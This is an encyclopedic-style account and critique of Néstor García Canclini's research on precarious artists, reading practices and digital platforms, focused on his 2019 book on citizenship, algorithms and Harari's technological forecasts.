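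Only 19% of the 175 people the team surveyed in Mexico City said that making art was their sole source of income. The others also taught, promoted cultural events or did administrative work. Interviews and observation showed how people moved between jobs. A visual arts graduate might work for six months as a photographer, design sets for a film, earn nothing for three months and then build web pages. One artist had studied for nine years and spoke English and French, but could not expect a car loan or maternity leave because none of her contracts lasted. When interviewers asked another artist where they would be in ten or fifteen years, the artist replied that every week there was a fog. García Canclini wrote that anthropologists found anxious people exploiting themselves where economists had seen the freedom of self-employment.

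The 19% represents about 33 people in a group the researchers selected, so it does not measure how Mexican artists in general make a living. The team also had no comparable figure for an earlier generation. Artists have often needed second jobs, so without that comparison the study cannot establish how far the "career" has given way to a string of projects, as García Canclini believes it has. The interviews are stronger evidence of the hardships of this life, including for well-qualified people.

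In 2016 three World Bank economists reported that in parts of Mexico, especially the border states, homicide rates were significantly associated with the share of young people neither studying nor working. García Canclini accepted the correlation but rejected the idea that lack of work automatically leads to crime. He pointed out that many young people without jobs turn to political movements or create work for themselves, and that many are victims of the violence.

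### Downloads, "prosumers" and Google

The young artists used digital networks to find partners and sell their work, and this changed what García Canclini had to study. In the Notife interview *Google es más poderoso que las cadenas de TV*, he said research in Mexico showed that music was changing fastest, because new musicians had almost no interest in physical discs and preferred downloads. Even adventurous publishers showed little interest in electronic books, but publishing houses were making authors sign separate contracts for paper and digital rights, without yet knowing who would buy the digital rights.

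García Canclini adopted the term "prosumer" for people who receive a message, alter it and pass it on, as a DJ does with other musicians' records. This extends his 1995 argument. A television viewer could only reinterpret a programme with the family, whereas someone with a computer could change it.

García Canclini did not think this made users and companies equal. Four groups still controlled 90% of the music market. Free downloads and social networks had begun to cut into their sales, but he saw a new concentration of power. Google was trying to appropriate millions of books and was, he said, a more powerful monopoly than the television networks or the four music companies had been. It looked generous for the moment, but he predicted that it would later restrict access and raise the price. He welcomed universities' efforts to scan their own libraries under more democratic rules.

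García Canclini based his remarks about musicians and publishers on research. His warning about Google was a forecast based on the size and speed of the company's acquisitions, and neither a household survey nor a few months with young artists could have tested it. To study platforms, he would need evidence about owners, contracts and rules as well as users.

### From the reader to the moment of reading

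García Canclini had already considered the different publics together in *Lectores, espectadores e internautas* ("Readers, spectators and internet users", 2007). Researchers had usually studied them separately, although the same person may read a novel, watch a film and answer messages in one evening. In a set of articles on García Canclini in the journal Chasqui, Pablo Escandón Montenegro called the book an unstated treatise on cyberculture.

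In 2013 García Canclini and his colleagues formed two teams, in Mexico City and Madrid, to find out how people now read. They started from a figure he distrusted, the average of 2.9 books a year that Mexicans read according to national surveys. The results for Argentina and Brazil were similar.

García Canclini likes to ask audiences what the ".9" means in an average of 2.9 books. The question is a joke, since averages usually have decimals. The more serious problem is that an average doesn't show how much individuals differ. If ten people average 2.9 books, one may have read twenty, three others three each, and the remaining six none. Those six may still spend hours every day reading news, emails and messages on their phones, but interviewers who ask only about printed books will record them as non-readers.

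A better questionnaire could correct some of this, but researchers first have to decide what to count. García Canclini told Fernández and colleagues that the sociologist Nathalie Heinich had helped him here by proposing to ask when there is art instead of what art is. (The philosopher Nelson Goodman had published an essay called "When Is Art?" in the 1970s.) Researchers who ask Heinich's question look for the conditions under which people in a given period or class treat something as art, rather than for an essence. García Canclini made the same change with reading, asking "when is there reading?" instead of "what is a reader?" To answer the new question, researchers have to watch people on buses, in waiting rooms and at work, whereas the old one would probably lead them to start with a person holding a book and measure everyone else against that picture.

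The teams therefore sought out people a study of library users would have missed, such as people living on the street. They also observed mothers who met to discuss novels, visitors to book fairs, and young followers of "booktubers", who review books on video. They wanted to learn how a person becomes a reader and what each group reads for. García Canclini concluded that people read as part of projects they share with others, so government campaigns that address each reader alone will achieve little.

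Ethnographers who spend months with a reading group cannot tell whether Mexicans as a whole read more than they did forty years ago. Only another survey, with broader questions, could settle that, and García Canclini noted that French researchers had begun to revise their surveys before 2012. But if the definition of reading is so broad that every glance at a phone counts, nobody will ever detect a decline. A teacher who worries that students no longer finish long texts still has good reason to count books.

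### Honours

Most of García Canclini's general honours date from his years at the UAM, though the Guggenheim Foundation gave him a fellowship for 1981–82, while he was at ENAH. The Universidad Autónoma Metropolitana made him a distinguished professor in 2001, and Mexico's National System of Researchers named him an emeritus researcher for life on 1 July 2007. In 2014 he won Mexico's National Prize for Sciences and Arts, in the category of history, social sciences and philosophy. The university's profile links the Latin American Studies Association's prize for *Culturas híbridas* with 1991–92, which supports the earlier of the dates given for it.

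The Faculty of Fine Arts in La Plata appointed García Canclini consulting professor together with Juan Carlos Romero, the artist with whom he had advised the Berisso muralists. Both men had lost their posts there in the 1970s, and García Canclini called the appointment a reparation in an interview carried by Notife. The Pontificia Universidad Católica del Perú's *Semblanza*, a biographical note for the ceremony at which it gave him an honorary doctorate, lists the National University of La Plata among the institutions that have also given him one. The Peruvian university's council had approved its doctorate on 24 September 2025, according to the university's *Programa* for the ceremony.

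## Essays on citizens, platforms and algorithms

In *Ciudadanos reemplazados por algoritmos* ("Citizens replaced by algorithms"), published the year he turned 80, García Canclini (2019) examines the owners and rules of digital platforms, which his studies of users had mostly left out. He wrote the book with support from CALAS, a Latin American and German centre for advanced studies in Guadalajara that publishes essays on the region's crises. He tried out his ideas on graduate students there and at a lecture in Buenos Aires, and members of a media seminar led by the communication scholar Raúl Trejo commented on several chapters. Bielefeld University Press made the book free to download in 2020, and there is also an open-access German edition, *Demokratie im digitalen Kapitalismus*.

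García Canclini did no new fieldwork for the book and examined no code. He took his evidence from opinion polls, national statistics, other researchers' ethnographies and his own earlier study of young artists. He calls the book an essay in two senses. The first is the scientific practice of trying something, failing and correcting it. The second comes from the philosopher Theodor Adorno, who thought an essayist could show the complexity of something nobody can yet explain. García Canclini also compares his method to montage, in which readers help join the fragments.

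The method suits a subject too large for one researcher, but it can't establish causation. García Canclini is also careless with some facts about the industry. He writes that Google bought Alphabet in August 2015, but Google created Alphabet as its own parent company.

### How citizens lose ground

García Canclini again starts from the liberal idea of citizenship, which involves a territory, guaranteed rights, parties and unions. He notes that it never covered everyone, as most countries did not let women vote until the mid-twentieth century. In his view, parties and unions have since shrunk into small leaderships that share out favours, and governments have handed economic decisions to distant companies and international bodies.

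He calls the outcome *desciudadanización*, the loss of citizenship in its classic sense. He points out that someone who rejects every party may still work hard for a feminist, student or neighbourhood movement. The causes also include corruption throughout the parties, the elitism of their leaders and the failure of the old ways of reaching agreement, so he warns readers not to take his title to mean that technology is devouring citizenship.

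He uses Latinobarómetro, a regular opinion poll in eighteen countries, to show the scale of the disaffection. In 2018 an average of 48% of respondents said democracy was preferable to any other form of government. The figure was 28% in Guatemala and El Salvador and 75% in Venezuela. The average was 52% in Latinobarómetro's 2024 poll.

These numbers can't show that algorithms are a cause. People across the region use largely the same platforms, so platforms alone do not explain a gap of 47 points between countries. Support also rose after 2018 while platform use kept growing. To detect an effect, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, or compare similar people with more and less exposure. The Venezuelan result suggests that some respondents were asking for a democracy they lacked rather than approving of the one they had.

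García Canclini advises caution with polls because they do not record the conditions that give an answer its meaning. He is less cautious when he writes that authoritarian views had spread from a third of Latin Americans in 1995 to two thirds in some countries. The chart he prints shows only the share who preferred democracy. The rest could have favored authoritarian government or answered that the type of regime made no difference to people like them.

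His best evidence about why people accept authoritarian leaders comes from the journalist Lamia Oualalou's research on evangelical churches in Brazil. When she asked people in poor districts why they went, they said they could sing, make friends and leave their children there, and did not mention theology. Members who lost a job could count on the others to find them a new one. The state, the Catholic Church and the left had withdrawn from these districts. Edir Macedo, a bishop who owns the country's second-largest television network, used it to support Jair Bolsonaro in 2018, and it broadcast an interview with him while the other candidates were debating on a rival channel. García Canclini concludes that theories of media manipulation explain little unless they also account for what followers get in return.

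### From spectators to data

Television changed politics before the internet did. García Canclini uses the term videopolitics (*videopolítica*) for politics conducted through television, which carries complaints to rulers but makes citizens spectators. He takes much of this account from a 1991 work by the Argentine scholar Oscar Landi. Debate moved from public squares to the screen, and viewers came to expect exceptional individuals instead of political programmes. In Chile and Uruguay, parties continued to mediate between voters and governments, but in Argentina and Colombia, parties were weak and came to depend on the media.

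People also turned to radio and television for what public offices did not give them, such as a repair, a hearing or justice. Broadcasters respond at once, without a court's procedures and deadlines. García Canclini grants that some listeners later formed neighbourhood associations and self-help groups. But he doubts that broadcasters often solved the problem, and now insists that an active spectator is not necessarily a citizen. This qualifies his work of the 1990s. He writes that it is no longer so easy to maintain that consumption is good for thinking, although he still denies that consumers are irrational.

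The use of data had changed in between. García Canclini follows the Belgian scholars Antoinette Rouvroy and Thomas Berns, who distinguish two ways of governing with information. Statisticians working for a ministry or a company used to ask people for particular facts for a particular purpose, usually to test a hypothesis. Companies now correlate billions of traces that people leave for other reasons, and need no hypothesis to start. Rouvroy and Berns call this second way "algorithmic governmentality". A citizen could refuse to answer a census taker or dispute the questions, but few people know which of their traces a company has combined or what it concluded from them.

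Google gives away maps, email and videos, and in return users give it information about their tastes and movements, though they can see almost nothing of the company. García Canclini calls this exchange the economy of bait, a term he borrows from the anthropologist Gustavo Lins Ribeiro. Amazon is present in millions of homes, but in Spain it declared only 289 million euros in 2017, while one estimate put its sales there at 4.2 billion. García Canclini asks whether citizenship is possible if the largest companies do not pay a fair share towards common responsibilities.

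### What are the algorithms thinking about?

In the chapter with this title, García Canclini argues mainly with the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, author of *Homo Deus* and *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*. Harari expects biology and computing to merge. He predicts that sensors on the body will turn emotions into data, giving algorithms enough information about people to advise them on what to study and whom to marry. He also expects differences between cultures to matter less once machines can translate them all into the same code.

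García Canclini calls this biotechnological determinism. He admires Harari for asking how much free will people have, but objects that Harari describes technology as if it developed without owners.

García Canclini responds to several of Harari's examples. Harari predicts that driverless cars will save lives by replacing drivers who drink or send messages at the wheel. García Canclini replies that intruders already fill people's screens with false news and unwanted advertising, and he sees no reason why they would not interfere with cars too. Harari also predicts that artificial intelligence will diagnose known illnesses, which will free money for doctors to do advanced research. García Canclini answers that companies choose which illnesses to study according to profit and reward doctors who order useless tests. When Harari remarks that web designers now try to satisfy the taste of Google's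 algorithm, García Canclini points out that Google is a company and that authorities have fined it.

The answer about medicine is stronger than the one about cars. Even if hackers attack driverless cars, the cars might still kill fewer people than human drivers do. But better diagnosis does not help patients who cannot get it, and Harari says little about who will have access.

García Canclini is least convincing on consciousness. Harari separates intelligence, the ability to solve problems, from consciousness, the ability to feel things like pain and love. García Canclini objects that, since psychoanalysis, the opposite of consciousness has been the unconscious, not feeling. But Harari had defined consciousness as feeling, so the two men are using the word in different senses. García Canclini's objection does not help answer whether a machine could be intelligent and feel nothing.

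### Artificial intelligence seen from the South

García Canclini thinks some things are easier to see from Latin America. An anthropologist who studies health care in poor parts of Mexico told him that millions of people can't afford mammograms and heart tests. They hope for a nearby clinic, or at least one reliable doctor, and a hospital full of computers means little to them.

He also disputes Harari's forecast that workers will soon have to fight irrelevance instead of exploitation. The anthropologist Carmen Bueno Castellanos had studied companies that invite the public to contribute ideas. In 2009 Fiat's Brazilian plant asked for proposals for a small city car. About 17,000 people took part and sent in 11,000 proposals, and six went on to the next stage. The company then made its decisions out of public view.

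Bueno considered the first stage inclusive and democratic. García Canclini disagrees, because Fiat knew from the start that it would reject almost everything. That alone proves little, since any competition has many losers. His better point is that participants enjoyed working unpaid for a company that kept control of the ideas and the profits, which he calls self-exploitation by consent.

His third argument is about order. The French philosopher Éric Sadin believes that algorithmic government tends to remove all friction from society. García Canclini finds this hard to imagine in countries where criminal organisations have advanced technology and use stolen data to stay ahead of the police. Officials in Guadalajara were inviting engineers who might lose their United States visas to move to Mexico's future "creative" capital, but the surrounding state of Jalisco had nine murders a day at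 the beginning of 2019. In a comment on the manuscript, Trejo said that nobody governs with data alone and that algorithms must be combined with other kinds of power. García Canclini included the remark in the book and built on it.

García Canclini ends up asking why so few people make the algorithms think and collect the results, a different question from the one in the chapter's title. He writes that bots already influence what people buy and how they vote because someone programs them to, and he considers this more urgent than whether robots will rule by 2050.

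### Who should control the data?

Harari discusses inequality, fearing that those who own the data could become a separate biological caste, and he asks whether governments or companies should control it. He would rather give his data to Mark Zuckerberg than to Vladimir Putin, though he suspects that Putin might get it anyway. García Canclini notes that this choice between governments and companies leaves out citizens.

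His reply begins modestly, suggesting that people still spend part of their lives offline and could use networks to join worthwhile communities and strengthen the social fabric. He then reveals that he took the phrases about community from Zuckerberg's manifesto for Facebook. The trick is a good warning about how easily a company can adopt its critics' language, but it leaves the chapter with almost no proposal of his own.

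García Canclini's proposals are in other parts of the book. He mentions independent audits of financial applications and a duty to account for how algorithms use personal information, but considers both partial. His main example is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which was approved in 2016 (not 2018, as he writes) and has applied since May 2018. Companies that break it risk fines of up to 20 million euros or 4% of their turnover, whichever is higher. He complains that Latin American governments had done nothing comparable and so left the matter to Washington, Beijing, Brussels and Moscow, where Latin Americans are "insignificant foreigners". He wants independent associations to press their own states and regional bodies to act. He does not say what a Latin American law should contain, or how a small country could enforce one against Google.

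### Hacking, protest and the vote

Many young people have stopped expecting the system to change and prefer to hack it. García Canclini uses the word broadly to cover breaking into computers, free downloads, skills that migrants adapt to a new country, and ignoring official institutions, which he calls "light" hacking. Such a broad definition is less useful, since a person who ignores an election has not interfered with it. He recognizes that hacking has no fixed politics. Supporters of Trump, Bolsonaro and the Spanish party Vox also used networks for their own purposes, including spreading false stories daily.

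García Canclini puts some hope in the messaging service Telegram. About 12,000 people marched in Moscow in April 2018 after a court ordered the company to hand over its encryption keys. He quotes the sociologist Manuel Castells, who had heard technical arguments both for and against the service's security. Later in the book, García Canclini nevertheless lists Telegram among networks that nobody can spy on. This overstates its security, because Telegram applies end-to-end encryption only to its optional "secret chats".

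He follows #YoSoy132 more closely than any other protest movement. In 2012 students at the Universidad Iberoamericana, an expensive private university in Mexico City, challenged the presidential candidate Enrique Peña Nieto about police violence during his time as a state governor. He took refuge in a toilet, and television stations blamed outsiders. In response, 131 students posted a video in which they held up their student cards, and supporters across the country declared themselves number 132. Students from about 90 universities joined the movement and organised a debate between candidates.

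Peña Nieto still won the election. A constitutional reform met some of the students' demands to open up broadcasting, but later legislation protected the two dominant television companies. García Canclini does not see the movement as simply a failure, because some of its members later helped the parents of the 43 students who disappeared in Iguala in 2014, and others stood for office as independents. He links the short life of such movements to the way their members live, moving from one temporary project to the next.

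The group he seems to admire most, a team of forensic anthropologists in Argentina, has lasted much longer. It began searching for victims of the dictatorship some 35 years before he wrote, and has identified 780 of the disappeared. It had recently brought in a physicist to help relate places, dates and political affiliations numerically. The case is useful for his argument because the team's method resembles what the platforms do with data, but its purpose is to identify individual victims.

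García Canclini describes the vote as the last act that brings citizens together and makes them appear equal, and as an identity that is now almost empty. His own evidence suggests that the vote has a little more value than that. After Mexico's government changed in December 2018, officials reopened the files on the 43 students and received their parents in the National Palace, though it took people outside the parties to keep the case open. The same government later withdrew money from organisations that helped the families of the disappeared.

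### Kant's questions in the plural

In the epilogue, García Canclini returns to his philosophical training. Kant asked "What can I know?", "What ought I to do?", "What may I hope?" and "What is man?" García Canclini changes "I" to "we" and "man" to "humans", and puts the questions to people who vote, protest and use networks.

He says that networks bring together the learning of distant cultures, but that companies and governments hide much of what citizens need. Even knowledge that reaches the public may change nothing. In Guatemala, a United Nations-backed commission against impunity brought 73 cases, which implicated more than 800 people and led to over 300 convictions. When the evidence extended to relatives of President Jimmy Morales, he expelled the commissioner.

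He recommends a citizenship based on experimentation and flexible cooperation, in keeping with the way he wrote the book. He also recognizes that companies use protest in their advertising. After demonstrators in Madrid carried banners reading "Another world is possible", Coca-Cola put the slogan in its advertisements. The Universidad Iberoamericana did much the same with #YoSoy132, filling billboards with "Yo soy Ibero".

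García Canclini compares citizens' hopes to those of television viewers who long for an ending and do not want anyone to spoil it. Politicians keep promising an ending, and he thinks people are right to distrust them. But people need something to hope for, and he wants them to be able to test it with reasons and evidence. When audiences ask whether he is a pessimist or an optimist, he answers that he is an "anti-sceptic".

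### Reviews, and his work since 2019

De la Torre (2021) reviewed García Canclini's book *Ciudadanos reemplazados por algoritmos* under the same title, in a text that began as a speech at the Guadalajara book fair in December 2019. In the abstract, De la Torre praises him for leading anthropology onto new ground and asking questions that nobody can answer yet. Brazilian reviewers focused on the book's political side. *How to be a citizen* (Rocha, 2020) is a critical essay on citizenship under global and digital capitalism, and Motta's *Como exercer a cidadania no mundo dos algoritmos?* concentrates on how digital networks alter the exercise of citizenship in Latin America.

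De la Torre's praise is fair, but it also points to the book's main weakness. García Canclini asks far more questions than he answers, and researchers could investigate many of them, such as whether personalised feeds make voters more volatile. He had admitted that the method of looking for small clues is good for discovering things, but that other kinds of knowledge have to justify what it finds.

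After the book he turned to cultural institutions and, as holder of a chair at the University of São Paulo, directed research on institutions, artists and communities in Brazil and Mexico. The subject follows from the book's last full chapter, where he wonders whether applications are replacing parties, churches and unions. He thought people still wanted institutions, and gave the example of the Argentine workers who reopened some 220 factories after the crisis of 2001 and ran them themselves.

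He finished the book about three years before chatbots came into general use. The artificial intelligence he discusses recommends films, ranks search results, targets advertising and steers cars, so the book does not cover people who confide in chatbots or let them do their work. His question about who programs these systems and who profits from them also applies to chatbots. His confidence that bots make no decisions of their own is harder to justify now that AI agents carry out long tasks with little supervision.

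He was still discussing the theme in Sánchez Sorondo's interview of 28 November 2026. Its headline quotes him as saying that a "dispossession" reduces people from citizens to users. According to the newspaper's introduction, he warns of the power of algorithms to control people but also sees enormous benefits from technology in certain areas. "Dispossession" was already a key word for him in 2019. He had taken it from the geographer David Harvey's phrase "accumulation by dispossession" and extended it to the loss of free choice and of the meaning of language.
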